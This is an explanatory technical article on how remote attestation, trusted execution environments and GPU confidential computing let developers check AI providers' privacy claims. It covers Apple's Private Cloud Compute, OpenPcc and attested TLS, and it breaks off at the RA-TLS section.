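# Remote attestation for AI cloud services: what it proves and what developers can check

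## How remote attestation works and which promises it is meant to replace

Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party, with a hardware-backed signature, what hardware and software it is using. Cloud companies combine it with processors that can block access to part of a computer's memory, even for the people who operate the computer. AI companies have adopted this combination because their customers send them source code, patient records and draft contracts, and want more than the company's promise about who can read them. With attestation, customers can check what software the server is running before they send anything.

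The typical customer is a developer whose application sends confidential prompts to a model that another company hosts. Encryption protects the prompt in transit and, if the host stores it, on disk, but ordinarily not while it is being used. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft report from the US standards institute NIST, point out that traditional cloud systems decrypt data to process it, which exposes it in memory. A language model cannot skip that step. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security firm and an AI company, explains that the computation needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, cannot yet deliver the scale and speed that large models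 need. The prompt is therefore briefly readable on a machine the developer does not control, and if that is an ordinary machine, whoever administers it can copy the prompt.

### Zero data retention as a policy

The developer's usual protection against this is a contract, often with a zero data retention (ZDR) clause, in which the provider commits not to keep prompts or responses after answering. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives a typical version. Under it, OpenAI does not retain eligible API customers' prompts or responses once it has processed a request, and its staff cannot review the content. The one exception is images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review and reporting because the law requires providers to report apparent cases.

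The commitment covers what happens after the answer is returned. It allows the provider to process data in memory and screen automatically for abuse while the request runs. It is also separate from a promise not to train on customer data, which a provider can honor while storing every prompt for a month.

Providers can and do change such terms. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had introduced 30-day retention for business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In September Anthropic announced another arrangement, in which the data stays in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), a Chinese news report. Courts can also order providers to produce user data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong essay,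 cites the copyright suit in which the New York Times obtained an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. That case is a good argument for zero data retention (ZDR), since a company cannot produce chats it never stored.

But the customer cannot tell whether the provider keeps the promise, because a response looks the same whether the server deletes the prompt or logs it. The section on Phala and NEAR AI covers findings from November 2026 about ZDR promises that did not hold. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk from inside OpenAI, Tetali argues that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can provide strong technical guarantees about how a provider's systems access and process data. The aim is to replace as much of the contractual promise as possible with guarantees the customer can test.

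### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The test uses a few standard cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length; SHA-384, a common choice here, gives 384 bits. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. Comparing two hashes is therefore enough to tell whether two files are the same. However, the hash of an unfamiliar program gives no clue to what the program does.

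A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this key signed it and that nobody has altered the message since. To establish whose public key it is, the checker uses a certificate, which is a statement signed by some authority that a given public key belongs to a given device. The authority's own key may need a certificate from a higher authority, and so on, forming a chain. For attestation, the chain runs from a key tied to one chip up to a root key that Intel or AMD publishes, which the checker obtains in advance.

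### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a machine, designed so that neither the operator nor the host system can read or change its memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three essential properties. The TEE's memory is inaccessible even to the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. Debugging features such as breakpoints and traces are off, so nobody can watch or alter the program as it runs. The TEE can also produce signed proof of the code inside it. The isolation must be in hardware because an administrator who controls the kernel can load other kernel software that disables a purely software barrier.

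Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX enclosed a single program. Most AI services now use a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, and so can run ordinary server software. Cloud companies run many virtual machines on one physical computer under a control program called the hypervisor, which can normally read all of them. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the two main technologies for confidential virtual machines, prevent this. The processor encrypts each protected machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain, and the hardware stops the hypervisor from altering or swapping that memory undetected. The operator can still switch the virtual machine off or limit its computing time, because neither technology protects against denial of service.

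The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the security claim to hold. In a confidential virtual machine, it includes the chip, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that the manufacturer supplies) and all the software inside the TEE. It excludes the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the cloud company's administrators. The benefit of excluding them depends on the design. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the 2025 white paper, sketches a system in which the only component of the model server that handles decrypted data is a small loader program. The loader decrypts the input, passes it to the AI chip and encrypts the result. As long as the loader runs correctly, the rest of the model server can change often without affecting the confidentiality of the data.

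The same post acknowledges that the features for sharing encrypted memory between the host and an AI accelerator were not yet well established, so Anthropic would meanwhile rely on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor. This interim arrangement puts the hypervisor back in the trusted computing base. GPUs that produce their own attestation evidence are one way to close this gap, and the section on Apple's Private Cloud Compute and OpenPcc covers them.

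### One attestation, step by step

The procedure begins before any client appears. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software and configuration loaded into the TEE. On SEV-SNP this covers the initial contents of memory. TDX has a register for the initial contents and further registers that the software updates as it loads more components. Each update follows the same rule. If *R* is the register's current value, *c* the next component and H the hash function, the new value is

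*R*′ = H(*R* ‖ H(*c*)),

where ‖ means that one string follows the other. Nobody can write a chosen value into the register, only extend it in this way. The final value therefore depends on every component and on the order of loading, and a component that loads late cannot erase the trace of one that loaded early. A verifier with a log of the components can redo the calculation and compare.

Next, the software inside the TEE generates a pair of keys and keeps the private key in protected memory. The client later encrypts its prompt so that only the holder of that private key can read it.

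The client then connects and sends a nonce, a fresh random number used to check that the report is not a replay of an old one. The software in the TEE hashes the nonce together with its own public key and requests an attestation report containing the hash from the hardware. Intel and AMD both reserve 64 bytes of the report for such data, which the hardware copies in without interpreting.

The attestation report, which Intel calls a quote, is signed evidence containing the measurements, the hardware and firmware versions, and data supplied by the software. On AMD machines, a security processor on the chip signs the report with a key derived from the firmware version and a secret unique to that chip. On Intel machines, the processor passes the contents to a small Intel-designed TEE, which signs them.

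The report then goes to a verifier, the program or service that checks it against signatures, reference values and a policy. A reference value is the measurement the checker expects to see for approved software. The policy settles matters of judgement, such as how old the firmware may be. A strict policy cuts the client off from every machine whose operator is slow to install updates, and a lax one admits machines with known holes. The main checks are these:

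| What the verifier checks | Against what | What a client that skips the check may wrongly believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature and certificate chain | The manufacturer's root key and its list of revoked certificates | That a real TEE produced the report, when an ordinary program forged it |
| Firmware version | The oldest version the policy allows | That the isolation holds, when the chip runs firmware with a published flaw |
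| Debug setting | Off | That the operator cannot read the memory |
| Measurement | The reference value | That approved software started, when a genuine TEE started something else |
| Nonce | The number the client has just sent | That the report is current, when someone recorded it last month |
| Public key in the data field | The key the client is about to use | That only the attested machine can read the prompt, when another machine holds the key |

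All of them have to pass, and they have to pass before the first byte of the prompt leaves the client.

### A report that fails one check

Suppose a company that makes software for clinics wants to send patient notes to a hosted model. The model's provider has published a reference value for its server software, beginning 9f3a. The company's client sends a nonce and gets a report from an AMD machine. The signature is valid, the certificates lead up to AMD's root key, and the firmware is recent. The measurement matches the reference value exactly. The client hashes its nonce with the server's public key and finds the same hash in the report's data field. But the policy field shows that the virtual machine started with debugging allowed.

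Perhaps an engineer at the provider left debugging enabled after a test, or perhaps someone wanted to look at the patient notes. The client cannot tell which, but a correct client refuses the connection in either case, because with debugging allowed the hypervisor can have the chip's security processor decrypt pages of the virtual machine's memory. On SEV-SNP, the measurement covers what was in memory at the start but not the debug setting, which has its own field in the report. A client that compared only the hashes would have wrongly believed that the provider could not read the notes. The provider could have read all of them, even though the hardware was genuine, the software was approved, and the report's signature was valid.

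It is easy to make the mistake of checking only the measurement, because it seems like the most important part. A developer can also make the opposite mistake of verifying the quote without comparing the measurement to an approved value. Phala's *Private Inference*, a product page from a company that sells attested computing, describes a client library that fetches a TDX quote with a fresh nonce and verifies it on the developer's own machine. If the developer has supplied a list of accepted hashes, the library also confirms that the measured release is an approved one. Without that list, it can establish that some software is running in a genuine TEE, but not whether that software is approved.

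### Who does the checking

The terms for the parties in remote attestation come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published in January 2023 as RFC 9334. The document is informational, prescribes no protocol and is meant to be neutral between makes of processor. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, and the relying party decides whether to deal with that machine. The verifier "appraises Evidence via appraisal policies", according to an earlier IETF draft, *RATS Arch & Terms* (2021), and issues attestation results, on which the relying party bases its decision.

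Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows that result to each relying party. One result can serve thousands of clients, and none of them has to understand Intel's or AMD's report formats. However, the result can become outdated before it expires. If it is valid for a day, it may describe a machine whose firmware has gone out of date since the check. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier and waits for the answer. The relying party can insist on its own nonce each time, but the verifier has to be reachable whenever a client connects.

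One program can also be both relying party and verifier. In Phala's description, the developer's client does both jobs, so the developer doesn't have to trust a separate verifier. A provider could instead run the verifier itself and send customers a signed "passed", but customers who accept that are again relying on the provider's word.

The identity of the relying party matters just as much, but descriptions of confidential AI systems often leave it out. The design in the NIST draft has four stages: set up a virtual machine with a TEE, configure an attestation service, configure a relying party, and release a key. In this design, the relying party is a service that uses attestation reports to decide what information a workload may have. The draft's worked example runs an encrypted AI model on sample health data. Bartock and colleagues have in mind an organisation that deploys its own model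 on rented machines and wants to shut out the cloud company. Our developer rents the model as well as the machine, and also wants to shut out the AI company.

In the design Anthropic sketches, a keyserver checks the hash from the boot process and releases decryption keys only to a machine that passes. According to the post, the decision about what to trust "ultimately rests on the keyserver". If Anthropic runs the keyserver, the arrangement protects the model's weights against thieves and keeps customer data away from software that Anthropic has not reviewed. But customers still learn about these protections from Anthropic. For stronger assurances of confidentiality, the post also mentions designs in which other parties validate the code and manage their own keyservers.

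### What a valid report establishes

When every check passes, the client can conclude that genuine hardware of a specific type started software with a specific hash and holds a specific key. Each part of this conclusion depends on a condition.

Proof that the hardware is genuine depends on the manufacturer's signing keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the service provider responsible for guaranteeing that the private key at the root of trust has not leaked and that the hardware measures correctly, since otherwise an attacker can forge the report. The client cannot check either point from the report itself. The signature also doesn't show where the chip is or who has physical access to it. For a patched platform whose configuration has been verified by attestation, the NIST draft claims only isolation "under normal operation" and a higher barrier for attackers.

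The launch measurement describes the software at the moment it was loaded. It does not change if the approved software later downloads and runs a script, or if an attacker breaks in through a bug. The registers that software can extend record a later change only if the software measures the new component before running it. The claim that the software holds a particular key is also partly an inference. The hardware signs whatever 64 bytes it receives, so a developer has to know that the measured program keeps the private key inside the TEE.

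The hash in an attestation report identifies a program but doesn't describe what it does. To get something like a ZDR promise from a valid report, the developer also needs to know, at least, that the hash belongs to source code somebody has examined and that this code does not store prompts, log them or send them elsewhere. The white paper similarly distinguishes authenticity, which is knowing that the workload is the real inference system, from containment, which is being able to audit where the data flows within it. Without the ability to audit, the data may still be safe, but the customer "must explicitly trust the model owner, not just the service provider". Attestation links a running machine to a particular program, and the report will be valid even if that program logs every prompt.

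An attestation report cannot verify everything a contract promises. It cannot show what a company does with data that has left the TEE by an approved route, such as an alert from an abuse filter. The LessWrong essay lists abuse monitoring, network operators and the hardware manufacturer among the things users still have to trust. A report also doesn't show how the model will answer, even when the measurement covers the weights file. The strength of the assurance also depends on how hard the provider tries to cheat. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use against adversaries including a deployer who subverts attestation or lies about which model is running. Commercial technology already existed for fifteen of the twenty, but none was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

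### Adoption at Anthropic and OpenAI

According to the LessWrong essay, Apple, Google and Meta already run confidential systems for AI in production. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known sellers of frontier models, have moved more slowly. In a 2025 post, Anthropic called its work an early sketch and said it was too early to forecast what features might result. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for such systems, describes the accompanying white paper as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November 2026 that a small group of customers had begun testing Private Inference, which combines confidential computing with what the company describes as strict, verifiable controls to isolate customer data while the model runs. The product is in alpha and has no published price, 凤凰网 reported, citing OpenAI's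 product page. It is one half of a package for businesses called Private Intelligence; the other half combines ZDR with automated safety checks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, adds that OpenAI first presented the package on 29 September, is still building the computing capacity it needs, and has set no date for general release. Faisal also writes that outsiders can independently verify the security of the attested environments, but does not explain how they would do so, or whether a customer gets the raw report and the reference values or only OpenAI's verdict on them.

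## Attesting the processor and the GPU together: Apple's Private Cloud Compute and OpenPcc

A report from Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP covers the processor and the virtual machine's encrypted memory. A large language model does most of its computing on a GPU, a separate chip with its own memory and firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, explains that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them. The code and data reach that memory over PCIe, the connection between the processor and its expansion cards, where someone who controls the host can read or alter the traffic.

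A processor report can therefore be valid on a machine that exposes every prompt. According to *TDX Confidential VM with non-CC GPU*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, older GPUs can be attached to a TDX virtual machine. TDX then protects data on the processor, but nothing protects it on the GPU. The machine can still produce a genuine TDX quote showing recent firmware and debugging off.

### The encrypted link between processor and GPU

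NVIDIA introduced a confidential computing mode with its H100 GPU and kept it in the Blackwell generation. The mode works only alongside a confidential virtual machine. According to Intel's documentation on GPU attestation (2026), the processor's TEE provides the attestation needed to trust the GPU and manages the transfer of data to it.

In confidential mode, the GPU keeps data in a protected region of its memory that the host cannot reach. It also hides most of its control registers, the addresses through which an administrator normally configures the chip. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the whole 16 MB register space of an H100 in steps of four bytes. They found that 7.94% of the fields returned values in normal mode, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what all of those 1,042 fields do.

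The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine sets up the encrypted link through a handshake with the GPU, using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). Both sides derive a shared secret and use it to derive separate keys for different channels and directions. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that both can reach. The GPU fetches it and decrypts it into its protected region. Results return the same way.

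Gu and colleagues found that this link leaks some information. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves much of the metadata readable. A malicious host could follow the status of commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop them. Large transfers also take measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size. None of this exposes a prompt directly. The researchers could not determine whether the path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs, has similar problems, because its software is closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

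### The GPU's own report

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. A chain of five certificates links the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA server whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

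The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component, and identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's firmware. The verifier uses these versions to look up reference values in NVIDIA's Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service, a store of signed files that NVIDIA generates when it builds the software. According to NVIDIA, the measurements cover hardware configuration, firmware, the state of the hardware at startup and during operation, and the small programs that the driver loads onto the chip. Anyone can query the store, and an IETF wiki page lists the commands. If a record differs from its reference value, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

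A developer can run these checks with NVIDIA's software or leave them to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed token with the result. NVIDIA runs this service in an attested enclave. A local verifier only partly reduces dependence on NVIDIA, since Intel's version still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA makes the chip, publishes the reference values and often does the verification as well.

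Attestation can fail without an attack. Intel's combined service returns no token when NVIDIA's service is unavailable. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns of a known fault in which GPU attestation fails with a mismatch in one measurement record until the operator fully stops and restarts the virtual machine. A strict client must reject the machine because it cannot distinguish this fault from tampering.

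The GPU's report does not cover the model, the server software or the driver in the virtual machine. The security company CENSUS tested TDX and an H100 together on Google's cloud, and explains in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) that the report confirms which firmware the GPU runs, but not that the driver that loaded it is trustworthy. A malicious driver could undermine the encrypted link by interfering with the SPDM handshake. Evidence about the driver has to come from the processor's side, so Google Cloud recommends Secure Boot, which lets the virtual machine load only GPU drivers signed by the Linux distribution.

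### Valid reports from different machines

Suppose a provider has two machines. Machine A runs approved firmware in a TDX virtual machine but has an old, unprotected GPU. Machine B has an H100 in confidential mode. A client sends a fresh nonce to A, which includes it in a valid TDX quote and forwards it to B. B returns a valid GPU report containing the same nonce. The prompt then goes to A, where the operator can read it in the GPU's memory. The shared nonce shows that both reports are recent, but it doesn't prove that they come from the same machine.

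A similar problem can arise between sessions on one machine. An operator can detach a GPU and attach it to another virtual machine, and any GPU report made before the move then describes a connection that no longer exists. Gu and colleagues include this reassignment among the attacks that NVIDIA's design must withstand.

Binding the reports prevents this substitution by making known software in the virtual machine responsible for the GPU evidence. CENSUS built such a chain by hand, because Intel's combined attestation did not yet work on the Google machines:

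1. The client sends a nonce. The server creates a certificate for encrypted connections and puts the nonce and the certificate's hash in its TDX quote.
2. The client checks the quote, including the software measurements, and then connects to the server. It confirms that the server is using the same certificate.
3. Over this connection, the client requests the GPU's attestation. The server checks that the GPU is in confidential mode and ready for work, obtains its report and has NVIDIA verify it.
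4. The client checks NVIDIA's token and only then uploads its data.

If the provider changes the server program to fetch a report from machine B, the program's hash changes and the client's check in step 2 fails. The client has to compare the measurement of the program that collects the GPU evidence, because if it checks only the firmware, the provider can replace that program without being caught.

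Intel's service can put the results for both chips in one token, but according to its documentation the GPU can be local or remote, so two sets of valid claims do not by themselves show that the chips share a machine. Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are working on a common token format for Microsoft's Azure cloud that would make this explicit. The draft *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) includes an optional field that records whether all the components are provably bound to each other, with the value "true", "false" or "unknown". Customers are supposed to release secrets only when all the components are bound and trusted. The result describes one moment, so the cloud must block any later change, such as adding a GPU, until there is a new attestation.

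*PRA-TLS* (2026), a protocol for attesting client applications, tests more directly whether two components share a machine. Each component derives a key specific to its machine's TEE. One encrypts a nonce and the other tries to decrypt it, which fails if they are on different machines. Some services in the audit of six attested inference systems, discussed in a later section, did not bind their two reports.

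Checking the processor and GPU together is called dual attestation or composite attestation. People also use "dual attestation" for other pairings, such as TDX with a virtual TPM, which the section on dstack covers. In each case, one party supplies two pieces of evidence about itself. In mutual attestation, each party supplies evidence about itself to the other. For example, a hospital's server and a model provider's server could each require evidence of the other's software before exchanging records.

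### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI features that need larger models than its devices can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that described the design, set these requirements:

- The system may use personal data only to answer the request, and must not keep it afterwards, even for logging or debugging.
- Technical means must enforce the guarantees, without depending on outside components such as a load balancer that decrypts traffic.
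- Staff must have no privileged way into a running server, even during an outage.
- An attacker must not be able to target one user's data without compromising the system broadly.
- Outside researchers must be able to verify the guarantees and confirm that the software they inspected is the software in production.

PCC tries to enforce through software and hardware the deletion that a ZDR contract only promises. The server deletes the data when a request is complete, and it encrypts its storage with a new random key on every restart. It has no remote shell or general logging tool. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited can leave the machine.

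Apple also tries to stop an attacker who has compromised a few servers from choosing whose data to read. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the device's IP address. The load balancer then offers a group of servers without receiving any information that identifies the user, and the device encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. A single compromised server could therefore decrypt only a small share of requests.

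Before encrypting any data, the user's device checks the servers' attestation. It sends data only to servers whose measurements match a release in Apple's public transparency log. Apple's software on the device runs this check, so the user doesn't have to do anything.

### What the transparency log adds

A provider that publishes reference values only on its website could show one customer a different value and run altered software for that customer alone. A transparency log makes this much harder to hide. It is a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot change or remove them undetected.

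Such logs commonly use a tree of hashes. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains. Changing an old entry changes the root, so anyone who has kept an earlier root can ask for proof that the current log only adds to the old one. A client can also check that a release is in the log without downloading the whole log. For a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to recalculate the root from one entry. The protection depends on clients and researchers seeing the same root, since a dishonest operator could otherwise maintain two logs.

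If Apple released software that stores prompts, the log would give researchers public evidence to examine, but it would not prevent the release. Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of adding it to the log, or when a relevant update is available if that is sooner. A device can therefore send data to a release that outsiders have not yet been able to inspect. Researchers also get mostly compiled programs, with source code for only some of the security-critical parts. *OpenPcc* notes that they can confirm which program is running but cannot rebuild it.

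Publishing PCC's software has helped outsiders look for flaws, and Apple pays for those they find. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Apple awarded a Sentry researcher $150,000 for a vulnerability in PCC's code. A server with such a flaw would still pass attestation, because its measurement would match the published release.

### Dependence on Apple

In the original PCC, Apple designed the chips, certified the servers, wrote the software and ran the service. *OpenPcc* objects that the operator and the root of trust were essentially the same party. Apple had a third-party observer monitor the validation of new servers and commissioned an independent audit of the controls on the system that provisions them. But customers still could not get hardware evidence from a company other than Apple.

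That changed in part in June 2026, when Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes the new version, which combines Intel TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, components that could leak user data if compromised must have attestation from at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, so that nobody can secretly add a machine.

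In this version, Apple counts the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base and includes them in its promise of public inspection, rather than relying on TEEs alone to keep out the host. This makes the trusted computing base larger than in a normal confidential virtual machine, but gives some protection if an attack from the host gets past the TEE. Apple said it would introduce the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview.

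Apple still supplies the client, and its devices accept only PCC software that Apple has approved. A developer who sends prompts to another provider's model has no equivalent client built into the operating system. They need a provider that supplies attestation evidence and a client that can check it.

### One request through OpenPcc

*OpenPcc*, published in June 2026, aims to provide similar guarantees with hardware that anyone can buy. Its prototype uses Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100 to run Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The system consists of a client, an inference node that runs the model, and a gateway that passes messages between them but cannot decrypt them.

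The company from the earlier example wants to send patient notes to a model. When the inference node starts, it generates its key pair inside the TDX virtual machine. The company's client requests evidence from the gateway. If the gateway has no current token, it passes the request to the node. The node collects a TDX quote and an H100 report and sends both to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service. Intel checks the quote, has NVIDIA check the GPU report, and returns one signed token.

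The token ties the encrypted session to the node. If *n* is the verifier's nonce and *k* the node's public key, it contains the value

*d* = SHA-512(*n* ‖ *k*).

This value fills the quote's 64-byte data field. The gateway returns the token and the public key to the client, which verifies Intel's signature, compares the token's contents with its policy, and recalculates *d*. If the gateway has substituted its own key, the last check fails.

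The client then combines its private key with the node's public key to produce a shared secret, derives an encryption key from that secret and encrypts the patient notes. It sends the encrypted notes along with its public key, which the node needs to derive the same encryption key. The gateway can read only the message's destination. The node decrypts the notes, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

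The node erases the decrypted prompt and its entries in the KV cache before it sends the answer. The model stores intermediate results in this cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every word. The cache matters for a ZDR promise because others have shown that a prompt can be reconstructed from its contents. The client keeps the session key until the token expires, so the next request can skip the attestation.

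The client's policy is weaker than the design. The paper says the client compares measurements of the firmware, kernel and application with published values, but its description of the prototype mentions only one TDX measurement, MRTD, which contains the hash of the virtual machine's firmware. If the client checks only MRTD, and not the registers that record the rest of the startup sequence, the provider can keep the firmware and replace the server with one that logs every prompt. It can also replace the code that collects the GPU evidence, which undoes the binding. The prototype also accepts firmware that Intel classifies as out of date.

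The client also relies on Intel's verdict, since it receives the token and not the original quote. CENSUS recommends comparing such a token with the quote, because otherwise the client trusts the online service instead of the hardware. Its testers found a bug while using Intel's service and reported it to Intel. OpenPcc separates the party that runs the model from the parties that vouch for the hardware, as intended, but the developer must trust Intel and NVIDIA both to make sound chips and to run their services correctly.

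### What the attestation costs

The evaluation measured the trust steps separately. Almost all the time goes into collecting the two reports and getting them verified:

| Step | Time | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting and verifying the processor and GPU evidence | 2,032 ms, or 3,305 ms on a cold start | Once per token |
| The client's three checks | 1.53 ms | Once per token |
| Calculating the shared secret | 0.378 ms | Once per session |
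| Deriving the encryption key | 0.007 ms | Once per session |
| Encrypting 1 to 64 KiB of data | 0.0012 to 0.0111 ms | Every message |

Reusing a token spreads the two seconds over many requests. For *N* requests per token, *OpenPcc* estimates the attestation cost of each request as

2,032 / *N* + 1.53 ms.

That gives 21.9 ms for 100 requests and 3.6 ms for 1,000. The estimate is slightly too high because it counts the client's checks in every request, although the client saves the result. A token in the prototype lasts five minutes. At the measured speed of 88 text tokens per second, about 206 requests with 128-token answers would fit into that time if run one after another, which adds about 11 ms to each. A developer who sends one request an hour would wait two seconds every time, unless other customers had kept the gateway's token current.

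To measure the effect on the model's speed, the researchers compared three arrangements on the same hardware. The first ran the model without TEEs or a gateway. The second added the gateway and the usual software for serving requests, but no TEEs. The third was OpenPcc, with TDX and the GPU's confidential mode turned on. They tested 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size (the number of requests the GPU processes together). For each combination, they ran ten warm-up requests and then took the median of 50 more.

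Compared with the gateway arrangement without TEEs, OpenPcc increased the time to the first word by a median of 6.73%. The increase was below 10% in 11 of the 16 combinations. The largest increase was 28.9%, for a single short prompt. The GPU finishes such a prompt quickly, so a fixed delay makes more difference. With the longest prompts and largest batches, the wait was 2,722 ms instead of 2,700 ms. The speed of producing the rest of the answer fell by a median of 3.78%.

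The 6.73% includes both OpenPcc's own overhead and that of the TEE hardware, because turning on OpenPcc in this comparison also turns on TDX and the GPU's confidential mode. The paper describes these results as separating the two, but that would have required a fourth setup, with the TEEs on and OpenPcc's attestation and encryption off. The timings in the table suggest that OpenPcc's own steps add little once a session has started, so most of the increase probably comes from the hardware. The paper instead attributes the 28.9% to the attestation call on the first request. That is unlikely, because one slow call cannot much affect a median of 50, especially after a warm-up.

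The gateway and serving software reduced speed more than the TEEs did in some cases. For long prompts in batches of 64, they cut each user's speed from 63 tokens per second to 26, with all confidentiality features off. Any hosted service has some overhead of this kind.

These percentages may not apply to newer hardware. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of Blackwell GPUs, attributes the performance overhead of confidential mode mainly to the encrypted link between processor and GPU, and finds that overhead relatively larger on Blackwell than on earlier chips. The results also exclude the normal network delay between a customer and a data centre, because the OpenPcc client, gateway and node all ran on one physical computer.

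### What OpenPcc leaves out

OpenPcc is meant to stop a cloud company or service administrator from reading or logging prompts and answers, even if they have privileged access to all the infrastructure. Its threat model excludes denial of service, prompt injection, jailbreaks and poisoned data. It also excludes flaws in the TEE itself, which it treats as the hardware manufacturers' responsibility. A later section covers physical attacks that exploit those flaws.

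Excluding side channels, which are leaks through timing or patterns of memory use, matters for language models. A model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into numbered pieces, reads different memory locations depending on the words. *OTRO* (2026) explains that an attacker can use this pattern to recover the prompt, even though the memory is encrypted. OpenPcc's attestation would still succeed on a machine under this attack.

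*OpenPcc* rates its own design as fully meeting all seven properties it considers necessary, including user anonymity and reproducible builds, but the prototype lacks several of the promised parts. It has no privacy relay, so the gateway sees the user's internet address. It starts from an ordinary Debian image that outsiders cannot rebuild to get the same measurement. It also has no transparency log. The researchers propose one signed by an independent operator, which would prevent the provider from changing the record on its own. For now, the developer has to trust the provider's account of what the measured software does.

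The prototype also works with only one GPU, while the largest models need several. Intel's service can check up to eight GPUs in one request, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted connections between GPUs on Blackwell systems. But the common token format from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over such connections. A model split across several GPUs has to share that data, so even a token confirming that every component is bound would not cover how that model handles a prompt.

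## Ending the encrypted connection inside the attested machine: attested TLS and relay attacks

OpenPcc's client encrypts each prompt to a key that comes with the attestation token. Most AI services instead use ordinary TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. Their connections often end at a load balancer, a machine that decrypts incoming requests and distributes them among the servers behind it. Suppose the clinic software company gets an attestation report from such a provider's inference server, and every check passes. The company's client then sends patient notes to the provider's web address, and the load balancer decrypts them. Whoever administers the load balancer can copy the notes before they reach the TEE, even though the report on the inference server was correct.

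*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to avoid this. The load balancer can forward the traffic without decrypting it, so that TLS ends inside the confidential virtual machine. Or it can decrypt an outer layer and forward an inner message that only the virtual machine can decrypt, as in Alibaba Cloud's confidential inference service. But a client cannot tell from an ordinary TLS connection whether it ends inside a TEE or in front of one. Attested TLS provides this information by tying the connection's keys to an attestation report.

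### The two secrets in a TLS connection

In TLS 1.3, the current version, the client and server use a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The client picks a secret number *x* and sends *g*^*x*, and the server picks a secret number *y* and sends *g*^*y*. Both can calculate *g*^*xy*, but an eavesdropper who sees only the two public values cannot. The client and server derive their encryption keys from *g*^*xy* and a hash of the messages sent so far.

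The server also has an authentication key. The public half is in its certificate, and the server uses the private half to sign the handshake, the opening exchange of messages. On the ordinary web, a certificate authority has confirmed that this key belongs to the owner of the domain name.

The server proves its identity with the authentication key, but the secrecy of the traffic depends on *y*. Someone who steals the authentication key cannot decrypt connections the real server has set up, but can choose a new *y*, sign the handshake with the stolen key and pose as the server to the next client. The attacks below depend on this impersonation.

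### RA-TLS, the 2018 design

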